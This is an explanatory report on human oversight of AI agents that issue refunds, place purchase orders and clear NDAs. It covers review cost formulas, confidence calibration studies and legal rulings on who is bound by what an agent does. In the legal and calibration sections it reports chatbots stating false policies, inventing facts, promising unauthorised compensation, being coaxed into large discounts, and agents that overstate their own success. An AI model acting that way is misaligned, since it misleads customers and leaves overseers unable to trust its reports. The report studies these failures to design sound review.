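# Human review of AI agents that grant refunds, order stock and clear contracts

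## What these agents decide, and where a person can step in

An AI agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, that can also act in other systems. In a company it might refund a customer, place an order with a supplier or pass a contract on for signature. Software has helped with all three jobs for decades, mostly by applying fixed rules or recommending actions that an employee then took, but an agent takes the action itself. Zhang (2026), in *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes this change in purchasing as a move from advisory systems to execution systems. Once the agent has placed the order, the company has committed money, possibly without anyone having looked at the individual case.

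A case here means one refund request, one order or one contract. Most companies have employees review some cases but not all, because reviewing every case would give up much of what the company hoped to save, and reviewing none would mean accepting whatever errors the agent makes. The share they review depends on what the agent is deciding.

### One case from each workflow

The products and sums in these cases are illustrations.

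A customer writes that a $45 lamp arrived with a cracked shade, and attaches a photograph. The agent looks up the order for the item, price and delivery date. It reviews the message, the photograph, the customer's earlier returns and the refund policy, then judges whether the photograph shows this lamp and whether the shade cracked before delivery. If it concludes that both are true, it instructs the payment system to return $45 to the card and tells the customer whether to send the lamp back.

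A shop is running low on dish soap. The agent reads the stock count, recent sales, orders already on their way, the supplier's delivery time and the current price. It can calculate that stock has fallen below the reorder threshold, but how much to buy is less clear, because last week's jump in sales may be a new level of demand or one café owner buying in bulk. If the usual supplier has run out, the agent may also have to judge whether another product will do. It then sends a purchase order, and the supplier starts packing.

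A new supplier sends a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which one or both sides promise to keep the other's information confidential. The agent compares it with the company's playbook, a written list of terms the company accepts, accepts with changes or refuses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes a tool for this job in *Legal*, its package of tools for in-house lawyers. *triage-nda* gives the tool's full instructions, which list ten things to screen, including how widely the agreement defines confidential information, how long the obligations last and which law governs. An agreement that passes is rated green and goes to signature the same day without a lawyer's review. Yellow means a lawyer looks at the flagged points within a day or two, and red means full legal review and no signature. If there is no playbook, the tool uses market-standard defaults and notes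 this.

The tool produces a report with a recommendation, so the company's own routing determines whether anyone reads a green agreement before it goes out. The tool's instructions include a green route that skips counsel, which is hard to reconcile with their direction that qualified legal professionals review all analysis before anyone relies on it.

### Fixed rules and judgment

The rule "Refund only within 30 days of delivery" needs no interpretation, so ordinary code can apply it by comparing two dates, without a language model. "Refund only if the item is unused" is harder to apply because "unused" can be read in more than one way. For example, a customer who paired headphones with a phone once, to see whether they worked together, has used them in one sense but not in another.

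*DRIP-R* (2026), a set of test cases built around ambiguous retail policies, contains almost exactly this situation. A customer wants to return headphones, a charger and a laptop cover that all arrived 11 days earlier, and says the only purpose was to check compatibility. The account already carries a warning about too many returns. The outcome depends on phrases such as "reasonable use" and "obvious signs of use", not on the time limit. Annotators marked every outcome that a service agent might plausibly choose. They agreed most often on a full refund or escalation, which means handing the case to a person to decide. If several outcomes are plausible to human readers, a reviewer's disagreement with the agent does not show that the agent was wrong.

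Policies that look like checklists usually mix the two kinds of test. In Anthropic's NDA instructions, the ban on non-compete clauses is close to a fixed rule, while the requirement that the definition of confidential information be "reasonably scoped" calls for a lawyer's sense of what is normal. The instructions also place a narrowly drafted residuals clause, which lets the receiving side go on using whatever its staff remember without notes, under two colours. It is compatible with green, but it also appears in the list of features that make an agreement yellow. The agent has to pick one, and may not pick the same one each time. Somebody has to rewrite the instructions to fix this, because taking more care over individual agreements won't.

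### Five points at which a person can act

A person can step in earliest by writing the policy and the limits, which apply to every case. The main tools are an authority limit, which sets the amount or type of case the agent may handle alone, and a cap on the total it may commit across all cases in a period. Zhang wants companies to encode spending limits, approved suppliers, substitution rules and escalation triggers in machine-readable form before an agent orders anything. A limit written in the agent's instructions works only as long as the agent follows it, whereas a payment system that rejects any refund above $200 (again an illustration) will block a larger one even if a customer persuades the agent to grant it.

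Limits cap losses but don't improve the decisions made within them, and a gap in the policy leads to the same mistake in every case it affects. Zhang gives a hypothetical example in which a manufacturer's system shifts orders to a second supplier during a shortage. The change is within the system's tolerances, and the parts arrive on time. Weeks later defects rise, and the second supplier turns out to offer different warranty terms, which nobody had thought to include in the rules.

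With approval before action, the agent proposes a decision and nothing happens until a person agrees. This can stop a bad decision before it has any effect, but it costs wages and makes the customer wait. Its protection is also limited by the reviewer's catch rate, the share of the agent's wrong decisions that the reviewer notices and corrects. A reviewer who sees the same photograph of a lamp as the agent may be no better able to tell when the shade cracked. If only proposed payments go into the approval queue, the reviewer also never sees wrong refusals, which are requests the agent denied but should have granted.

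Escalation takes less of reviewers' time because a person decides only the cases that a rule or the agent picks out. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that run agents. In some of these teams, a second model scores its confidence in each output, and experts review the outputs with low scores. The team also spot-checks a random share of those with high scores, because an output can be wrong even when confidence is high.

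A company can also let the agent act but build in a delay so that a person has time to cancel. A refund might stay pending for an hour, a purchase order might go out with the evening batch, and an NDA the agent has cleared might wait overnight before anyone signs it. The delay helps only if someone is watching or an alarm goes off. It suits large numbers of similar errors, such as refunds that each look ordinary but add up to an unusual hourly total.

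The best evidence for letting agents run and stepping in when needed comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of the company's coding agent. New users let it run without manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9 percent of turns against 5 percent. Anthropic concludes that oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic sells the agent, so its conclusion calls for some caution. The larger difficulty in applying it to refunds is that programmers can test code and watch the agent work. A refund is over in seconds, so nobody can interrupt it unless the business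 has built in a delay.

Reviewers can check decisions after the agent has carried them out, usually by examining a sample. This is too late to correct those decisions unless the company can still reverse them. But reviewers can use the sample to estimate the error rate and identify recurring mistakes, which gives the company a reason to tighten or loosen the agent's limits. Checking afterward is also the best chance of finding requests the agent approved but should have denied, when nobody has a motive to report them.

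People appeal decisions that hurt them, so appeals tend to miss mistakes in someone's favor. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund for a broken lamp knows that it arrived broken and will sometimes write back, which alerts the company to the error. A customer who receives $45 by mistake does not write back, and a supplier who gets an order for ten times the usual quantity may ship it. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that an agent decides well, and weaker still if appealing is tedious.

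### What an error costs in each workflow

The same point of intervention is worth more in one workflow than in another, because the errors behave differently.

| | Damaged-item refund | Reorder of a shelf product | Supplier's NDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum at stake | Usually the price of the item, known in advance | Unit price times quantity, known in advance | No price in the document; depends on a later dispute |
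| Undoing an error | Easy after a wrong refusal; hard after a wrong approval, since the customer has the money | Easy before shipment; afterwards a return, a discount or a full storeroom | Needs the other side's consent; nobody can take back disclosed information |
| When it shows | Within days if the customer complains; a wrong approval perhaps never | Within days or weeks, as goods arrive or the shelf empties | After months or years, or never |
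| Who bears it | The company after a wrong approval, the customer after a wrong refusal | The company, and sometimes the supplier | Mainly the company |

Refunds are small, so the risk comes from repeated mistakes. Two thousand wrong approvals of $45 add up to $90,000, and a manager would not have noticed any one of them. Wrong refusals do not appear in the accounts as a loss, because it is the customer who loses the money.

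An ordering error is harder to hide because the goods have to be stored, but it can still harm the wrong party. In another of Zhang's hypothetical cases, an agent buys during a price spike, within its programmed tolerance, and the invoices differ from the expected cost by 12 percent. The buyer disputes the agent's authority to pay such prices, the supplier insists that the order was valid, and a small supplier may wait a long time for its money while they argue.

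Mistakes are harder to spot in NDAs than in refunds or stock orders. Most NDAs never lead to a dispute, so a badly drafted one that the agent cleared can look the same as a good one for years. The company can't find these mistakes by waiting for complaints or tracking outcomes, so a person has to reread some of the agreements to check whether the agent was right to clear them.

### Limits that companies already set for staff

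Since long before AI, companies have let employees commit money without asking, up to a limit that depends on the employee's role. Accountants call this delegated authority. Emory University's *Goizueta Business School Signature Grid* divides contracts and purchases at $10,000, $75,000 and $250,000. It marks three roles for the lowest band and one for anything above $250,000. Emory University's *Campus Life Division Security Matrix* uses different thresholds and has separate bands for purchase requests, direct invoices and contracts. This difference between two divisions of one university suggests that the limits follow local spending more than any general theory.

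Limits based on amount are of little use for documents without a price, such as NDAs. The software company Mattermost instead assigns signers by type of contract. Under its *Company Agreements*, the head of legal may sign NDAs and the director of accounting may sign vendor contracts, but a contract goes to the chief executive if its terms, such as non-standard liability, could materially affect financing or a merger. An agent that clears NDAs likewise needs a limit based on their clauses.

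Another control, besides limits, is separation of duties, the rule that whoever requests a payment may not also approve it. Contracts can have a similar rule. Under GitLab's *Sales Guide*, nobody in the software company's sales department may sign an agreement, and the legal department must approve each document before anyone signs it. This leaves the signature to someone who does not earn a commission on the deal. An agent earns no commission, but if it picks the supplier, places the order and releases the payment, it can carry a single misreading through all three steps, and the person who might have noticed it at the second step is no longer there.

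Staff limits also rest on an unwritten assumption that a clerk can handle only so many cases in a day. Zhang observes that purchasing controls assume human review cycles, and that decisions that took hours or days can now take seconds. If a clerk with a $200 limit misunderstands the policy, the damage after one morning is modest, but an agent with the same limit and the same misunderstanding may have answered everyone in the queue by then. An agent therefore needs a total cap as well as an authority limit.

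Experts disagree about how far the old bands should carry over. In *From Automation to Autonomy*, an analyst's overview of agents in procurement, Romano (2026) advises companies to keep human approval for supplier awards, contractual commitments and significant purchases. Taken literally, this advice covers every green NDA and every order of dish soap, since both bind the company. Companies don't require a vice president's approval when a junior buyer orders soap, and there seems to be little reason to require it when an agent does, provided the limits hold.

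### How far agents act alone today

There are few public data on what these agents decide and where a person can step in, and most measure something slightly different. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 percent of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue say their organisation is scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22 percent. The shares for single functions are far lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* uses the same survey and gives 9 percent for service operations, 5 percent for supply chain or inventory management, and 5 percent for risk, legal and compliance. These figures don't show whether a person approves what the agents do.

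From July to October 2025, Pan and colleagues surveyed 86 systems in production or pilot use. They found that 68 percent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent ran fewer than five. Systems that face outsiders had especially tight workflows, with mandatory approval at critical steps. But a step count is a poor guide to how closely people supervise refunds, because an agent can look up an order, read the policy, pay the customer and write to them in four steps, before anyone intervenes.

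Anthropic used usage data rather than survey answers, sampling nearly a million tool calls, the single actions that agents take in outside systems. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. The company used its own model to classify the calls and found that the model tended to report human involvement where there was none, so it treats the 73 percent as an upper bound. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, while customer service, finance and e-commerce made up a few percent each, so the average mostly describes programmers. The model rated some activities as highly autonomous, including sorting customer service requests.

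Fortune (2025) reports that executives in a survey tended to keep agents out of customer-facing and mission-critical work, and that security and privacy were their most common worry. None of these sources gives the number of refunds, orders or contracts that went through without human review. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) reports that 61 percent of the leaders surveyed expect most of the agents in use to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them.

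## Working out which cases are worth a person's time

A review costs about the same whether the agent was right or wrong, but it saves money only when the agent was wrong and the reviewer notices. To decide which cases a person should approve before the agent acts, a company can compare the cost of a review with the loss it expects the review to prevent. The sums and percentages in the worked examples are illustrative.

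### The break-even amount

Let p be the probability that the agent decides a case wrongly, L the loss if the wrong decision takes effect, d the reviewer's catch rate and c the cost of one review, including wages and delay. Four minutes of a clerk's time at €36 an hour costs €2.40. If the delay costs another €0.60 on average, for example because some customers write again to ask where their money is, c is €3.

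If nobody reviews the case, the company expects to lose p × L. If somebody does, the company pays c for certain and still loses L whenever the agent is wrong and the reviewer misses it. Its expected cost is then c + p × (1 − d) × L. Review is cheaper when this second figure is below the first, which simplifies to:

p × d × L > c

The break-even amount, c / (p × d), is the sum at stake above which a review saves more than it costs. If the agent makes an error in 2% of cases (p), the reviewer catches 70% of those errors (d) and a review costs €3 (c), the break-even amount is about €214. The reviewer catches an error in 1.4% of cases, or about one in every 71 reviews, so each error caught has to be worth at least the €214 or so that those reviews cost.

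A mistake can cost less than the sum on the invoice. A wrongly approved refund usually costs the full amount, but a company that orders too much dish soap still has the soap. If the mistake costs a fifth of the order's value in storage and discounts, a review is worth its cost only for orders above about €1,070.

### Reviewers' mistakes and recoverable losses

Reviewers sometimes overturn decisions that were right. Let f be the share of right decisions that a reviewer wrongly overturns, and M the loss each time. The condition becomes:

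p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M

Even a small f matters, because an agent that is wrong 2 percent of the time makes 49 right decisions for every wrong one, so the reviewer has far more chances to introduce an error than to catch one. If M equals L, an f of 0.5 percent raises the break-even amount from €214 to about €330, and an f of 1 percent raises it to about €714. At roughly 1.4 percent, the reviewer does as much harm as good, so review is not worthwhile for any amount.

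Money the company would have recovered anyway, through a returned product or a cancelled order, also doesn't count as a benefit of review. If the company would recover a share r of the loss, the left side of the condition becomes p × d × (1 − r) × L. If half the loss is recoverable and we ignore the reviewer's own mistakes, the break-even amount doubles to about €429.

The value of r is easy to overestimate. A supplier may accept every cancellation that arrives before shipment, but if the company notices only a third of its bad orders in time, it recovers the money on only a third of them. M needs the same correction because a customer whom a reviewer wrongly refuses may appeal and get the money.

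### Why one money limit doesn't fit every case

Suppose the €214 break-even amount applies to damaged items, and the agent is wrong in 10 percent of claims for missing parcels. With the same reviewer and review cost, the break-even amount for missing parcels is about €43.

A single compromise limit of €100 is wrong for both types of claim. Reviewing a €150 damaged-item claim costs €3 and saves €2.10 on average. An €80 missing-parcel claim goes through without review, although a review would have saved €5.60. Raising or lowering the limit helps with one type and makes the other worse.

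Differences in the catch rate, d, also change the break-even amount. A reviewer who has only the customer's photograph may catch 10 percent of the wrong decisions on damaged items, which makes the break-even amount €1,500. Giving that reviewer the carrier's records could do more good than changing the limit. The company has to measure d, for instance by planting known errors in the queue, because reviewers who agree with the agent nearly every time may be missing its mistakes.

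### The reject option and learning to defer

The calculation is older than language models. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, some of which were too worn or distorted to identify with confidence. Chow let the machine decline to read a character, a choice researchers call the reject option, assigned a penalty to each possible outcome and looked for the rule with the lowest expected penalty. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out how the error rate changes as the machine declines more often.

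The usual modern form of the rule sets the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of a rejection at some fraction of that. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a rejection cost of 0.2. The machine then answers if it is more than 80 percent sure, so it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88 or 96 percent. A company rarely knows p exactly, but it only has to know whether p is above or below c ÷ (d × L), and for very small or very large sums a rough estimate is enough.

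DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the same reasoning to language-model agents. They prove that an agent that accurately estimates its probability of being right should escalate when that probability falls below 1 − c ÷ L. They assume the person's decision is always correct, which means a catch rate of 100 percent. On that assumption, the break-even amount for damaged items would be €150 instead of €214.

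Human reviewers are better at some cases than others, which the reject option ignores. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which a model learns to hand cases to a person based on the person's strengths and weaknesses as well as its own. In their example, a model is poor at detecting a rare form of melanoma, but the doctor working with it is even worse, so the model should decide the case itself despite its doubt. They also prove that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer where the person performs equally well on every case. Their experiments used partly simulated decision-makers because real data were hard to get.

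Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to use samples of an expert's past decisions to train both the part of a system that decides cases and the part that defers them to the expert, together. A company that buys its agent from a vendor probably won't train such a system, but it can record how often its reviewers are right on each type of case and stop sending them the types on which they do no better than the agent.

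### Testing a common escalation rule

Guides for people who build agents often recommend simpler rules. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, recommends that an agent escalate if its probability of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. *A2H* (2026), a proposed standard for how agents contact people, has similar triggers for low confidence and irreversible actions, and adds one for an agent stuck in a loop.

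In Roitman's rule, low confidence stands for a high p in the formula, irreversibility for an r of zero, and the spending limit for a large L. But the formula multiplies these quantities, while the rule checks them one at a time.

A company might set the confidence threshold at 90 percent and the spending limit at €200. Its agent is 91 percent sure that a €190 order is right, and the company could recover half the money if it isn't. The order passes all three tests. But if reviewers catch 70 percent of mistakes, a review would save about €6 on average and cost €3, so a person should check the order.

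*A2H* gives transferring funds as an example of an irreversible action, so the rule, applied literally, sends every refund to a reviewer. For a €5 refund, that means spending €3 on review to prevent an expected loss of 7 cents.

A fixed confidence threshold has a similar problem, because the right threshold depends on how much money is at stake. With €20 at stake, a review is worth its cost only when the agent's chance of being wrong exceeds about 21 percent. With €2,000 at stake, that figure falls to about 0.2 percent.

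The rule "always ask before doing something irreversible" is useful when a company has no error data. If the action could wipe out a customer database, L is so large that nearly any p justifies a review, so the rule gives the same answer as the formula. For refunds and routine orders, the company soon has enough decided cases to do better than this rule.

### Does an agent's confidence track its accuracy?

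The easiest way to get p for each case would be to use the agent's own confidence. This works only if the confidence figure is calibrated, meaning, for example, that the agent is right in 90 percent of the cases where it reports 90 percent. The figure also has to discriminate, meaning that wrong decisions tend to get lower figures than right ones.

An agent's confidence scores can be well calibrated without separating its correct decisions from its mistakes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a system that always reports its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated. If an agent is right on 98 percent of refunds and reports 98 percent confidence on every one, the figure is correct but doesn't help the company choose which refunds to review.

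The worst results come from programming. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult coding tasks, then asked a second agent built on the same model how likely each solution was to be correct. The average estimates were 73, 77 and 61 percent, while the true success rates were 35, 22 and 27 percent. The estimates also barely distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones. When a correct and an incorrect solution were paired at random, the correct one had the higher estimate 51 to 58 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent by chance.

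Asking the second agent to look for bugs instead of confirming the solution brought the estimates closer to the truth. For one model, this was only because every estimate fell by about the same amount, which doesn't help anyone choose between cases. For the other two, the estimates fell further on failed solutions than on successful ones, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

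Results are more favourable in customer service. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, partly on simulated airline customers who wanted refunds, cancellations or changed bookings. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, and discrimination had generally improved on the airline tasks, though not on a set of research and file-handling tasks. Only 26 airline tasks remained after those with known errors were removed, too few to establish how well confidence would work on a real refund queue. The most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund amount.

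A company that checks only a model's average estimate of its own accuracy can also miss large errors on particular types of case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80 percent, close to its true accuracy of 78 percent. But for individual groups of cases, the estimate ranged from 38 points too low, among loan applications, to 27 points too high, among comments.

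The models also differed in how much risk they took. Some were as likely to act as to escalate when their accuracy was barely above 50 percent, while others escalated most cases even when it was above 90 percent. Neither size nor model family predicted these differences. Replacing the model in an agent may therefore make a company's review queue much longer or shorter, even if the cases and the policy stay the same.

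Telling the model what errors cost helped, especially when the model also reasoned at length before deciding. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices between acting and escalating rose from 65 to 87 percent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained a smaller model to do the cost calculation explicitly, and it chose correctly almost every time when the prompt included an accuracy figure for that kind of case. Without the figure, the model generated its own, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and calculated correctly from the wrong number. The company therefore has to supply the error rate, and ordinary code can then do the multiplication.

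### Better ways to estimate the chance of error

The most dependable estimate of how likely the agent is to be wrong comes from its record on the same type of case. A reviewer takes a random sample of decided cases of one type, decides them again without seeing the agent's answers, and counts the agent's mistakes. Each type should be narrow enough that its cases are about equally hard, so "missing parcel, no signature" is more useful than "refund".

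A small sample gives only a rough estimate of p. With four errors in 200 cases, the estimate is 2 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 percent, so the break-even amount could be from about €85 to €780. A sensible company would start with a limit near the bottom of that range and raise it as the record grows.

The agent's reported confidence can still help within a type of case. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that confidence scores are useful for ranking cases but can't be read as probabilities until someone corrects them against real outcomes. To do this for missing-parcel claims, the company groups past claims into bands by the agent's reported confidence and measures the error rate in each band. If the agent was wrong on one in eight of the claims it marked "95 percent", the company uses one in eight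 as the error rate for that band. If the error rate is the same in every band, the company ignores the confidence figure.

Developers can also train the agent on how its tasks turned out. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) did this with small models in text-based simulations, and the agent's confidence became a usable early warning of failure. The agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt at a task from a bad one. A company can get much the same information without training the agent by measuring the error rate for each type of case.

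Another signal is disagreement between repeated runs. The company has the agent decide the same case several times without carrying anything out, and sends the case to a person if the answers differ. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found that agents often succeeded on some runs and failed on others, even when the researchers turned off the models' deliberate randomness where the provider allowed it. Many models also did worse when the instructions were reworded, so it makes sense to vary the wording between runs. If a claim for a cracked lamp succeeds or fails depending on how the customer phrased it, a person should probably decide it.

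An agent's runs can all agree and still be wrong, because an agent that misreads the return policy may misread it the same way five times. Different models can also agree on a wrong answer. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict, before any work began, whether a coding task would succeed, all three gave the same answer for 87 percent of tasks, and only 13 percent of those shared answers were right. A company should check how often the agent is wrong when its runs agree before skipping review because they agree.

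Missing records are the easiest warning sign to detect, because ordinary code can look for them before the agent starts. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey, distinguishes ambiguous cases from cases unlike anything the model has seen before. Missing information is one cause of ambiguity, and more training doesn't supply it. If the carrier's delivery scan is absent, neither a better model nor a reviewer can determine whether the parcel arrived, so the case should go to someone who can get the scan, or back to the customer with a question.

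Unfamiliar cases need a different response because the measured error rate doesn't apply to them. When a shop starts selling furniture, the agent's error rate on lamp refunds is a poor guide to how well it will handle claims for scratched tables. The shop can set a low limit on the furniture refunds approved without review while the agent builds up a record on them.

It also helps if the agent gives a reason when it hands over a case. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and agents working together, an agent that declines to act labels the case with a reason, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policy or lack of authority. If many cases have the same label, the company may be able to fix the cause instead of paying people to keep reviewing the same problem. For example, it might connect the agent to the carrier's records or rewrite an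 unclear clause.

### When there are more cases than hours

A team can use the break-even amount as its cutoff only if it has enough reviewers for every case above it. Otherwise, it has to choose which of those cases to review, and starting with the largest sums or the least certain decisions usually wastes time.

Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) study this problem in *A new perspective on classification*. One of their examples is fraud investigators who can examine only a few of the day's suspicious transactions. They prove that the best assignment puts the cases with the highest expected payoff first. Their model gives every case one slot. If some reviews take much longer than others, each case's payoff has to be divided by the minutes its review takes, which gives the loss averted per minute, p × d × (1 − r) × L ÷ minutes.

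For one refund team, with none of the money recoverable, the figures might look like this:

| Claim | Sum | p | d | Loss averted per review | Minutes | Loss averted per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parcel | €90 | 10% | 70% | €6.30 | 4 | €1.58 |
| Damaged furniture | €900 | 5% | 80% | €36.00 | 30 | €1.20 |
| Damaged small item | €300 | 2% | 70% | €4.20 | 4 | €1.05 |

A team that started with the largest sums would review two furniture claims in its first hour and prevent €72 in losses. In the same hour, it could review 15 missing-parcel claims and prevent about €95 in losses.

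All three types are worth reviewing, since even an hour spent reviewing claims for damaged small items prevents €63 in losses and costs €45 in wages and delay. If such claims regularly go through unreviewed because the team is busy, the company would save money by adding a reviewer.

Cases arrive throughout the day, so the team can't rank them all in the morning. It can instead set a minimum loss averted per minute of review, raising it when the queue grows and lowering it when reviewers are idle. It only makes sense to rank cases against each other if the same people can review them, because a lawyer with a free hour can't help with the refund queue.

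### Losses that are hard to price

The formula can give a bad answer if L includes only losses that appear in the company's accounts. Wrong refusals don't appear there, so reviewing them would never seem worth the cost. L also has to include the money the company owes the customer, the trouble of appealing, the chance that the customer doesn't come back, and any harm to suppliers.

It may be impossible to say what a bad clause in an NDA costs, but it is easier to work out how much it would have to cost to justify a review. If a lawyer's review costs €50, the agent wrongly clears 1 percent of agreements and the lawyer catches half of those, review breaks even when a wrongly cleared agreement costs €10,000 on average. The head of legal then only has to judge whether the real figure is higher. It probably isn't for agreements that cover only a sales presentation, but it may well be for those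 that cover unreleased product designs.

Some cases shouldn't go through the formula. If a customer wants €15 back because a charger caught fire, the refund is trivial, but someone has to find out whether other chargers are dangerous. A keyword rule costs almost nothing to run and can pick out most such messages, whatever the refund amount.

An average error rate can also hide unequal treatment. An agent that makes mistakes in 2 percent of cases overall may make them much more often with customers who write in a second language. Sending those customers' cases to a person helps only if the person treats them better than the agent does, and Madras and colleagues warn that passing cases to a biased reviewer can make the whole system less fair. The company should therefore compare both its agent's and its reviewers' error rates across groups of customers.

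## Where the law requires a person, and who is bound by what the agent does

Few laws require a person to approve a refund, a stock order or a non-disclosure agreement before an agent acts on it, but where one does, the company must carry out the review even if it costs more than it saves. More often, the law lets a customer ask for a person to review the decision afterwards. The company is usually bound by what the agent did, whether or not a person reviewed it first.

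### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case on this point concerns an airline refund. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the family, and its chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could still claim one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within days, but the airline refused to pay. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

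Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that costs someone money because they reasonably relied on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, though people often attribute his wording to the airline.

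Rivers called the argument "remarkable" and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its site against another. He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

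PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) overstates the ruling in claiming that it established companies' liability for what their AI systems state on their behalf. The tribunal hears claims only up to C$5,000, as McKeen's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* (2024) notes, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada never produced the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so Rivers did not have to decide whether better terms would have protected it. The airline also gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might still argue that it took reasonable care.

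The chatbot in this case only gave information and could not pay anyone. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law, which dealt with pre-programmed tools. Courts had long held companies to the output of such tools. In 1972, for example, a US appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake.

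### Later rulings in Munich and Hangzhou

On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for false claims in the AI summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two local publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the defence that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources (Heaton, *You can't blame the AI*, 2026). The court's reasoning resembles Rivers's answer to Air Canada, but the publishers were not customers relying on a promise. The ruling may not last, since Google plans to challenge it (TechCentral, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*, 2026).

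A Chinese court reached a different result. A user surnamed Liang had asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for nearly ¥10,000 and lost in January 2026. Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* reports that neither side appealed. The court held that an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot make a binding promise. According to Sixth Tone, the court added that the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on its behalf.

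Rivers and the Hangzhou court both refused to treat the chatbot as a legal person, yet Air Canada lost and the Chinese developer won. The difference probably has more to do with what each company had set its chatbot up to do. Air Canada used its chatbot to answer questions about its own fares, while the Chinese developer offered a general-purpose assistant that nobody had set up to settle compensation claims. The Hangzhou defence would therefore be hard to use for a retailer that connects an agent to its payment system and instructs it to decide refunds.

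Courts in many countries have not yet had to decide who is bound by what an AI agent does. In *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha found no reported South African case on a chatbot's misstatements, though they expect courts there to find the Canadian reasoning persuasive.

### Orders that nobody read

In the US, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, covers orders placed by software. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without review by an individual. Under section 14, such a program can form a contract with a person, or with another such program even if no individual was aware of what the programs did or of the resulting terms. The drafters' commentary treats the program as a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the result. The commentary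 also anticipates programs that act autonomously and leaves courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

When an agent orders €20,000 of dish soap, the company can't escape the contract just because no employee saw the order. A €5,000 limit in the agent's settings may not help either if the supplier didn't know about it. Under the rule of apparent authority, a company that lets someone appear to have the power to make a deal is usually bound to outsiders who reasonably believed in that power. In Zhang's example of an agent that bought during a price spike, the buyer disputed the agent's authority, but the supplier would probably have the better case.

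A company can remove much of this risk by telling suppliers in writing that orders above €5,000 are valid only after a named employee confirms them. A supplier who ships €20,000 of soap without that confirmation can hardly claim to have relied on the agent's authority.

Apparent authority also has limits when the other side has good reason to doubt the deal. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses an unverified Reddit post about a chatbot that gave a customer 80 percent off an order of more than £8,000, and argues that a business should stand behind what its chatbot offers. But a customer who has spent an evening coaxing a discount out of a chatbot may know that the shop never meant to offer it, and contract law generally doesn't hold the shop to the discount in that case.

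### Mistakes by trading programs

It is harder to say what the other side knew when the other side is also a program. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). In April 2017, a fault cut the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine off from outside price data. A program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 then sold ether for bitcoin on the exchange at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

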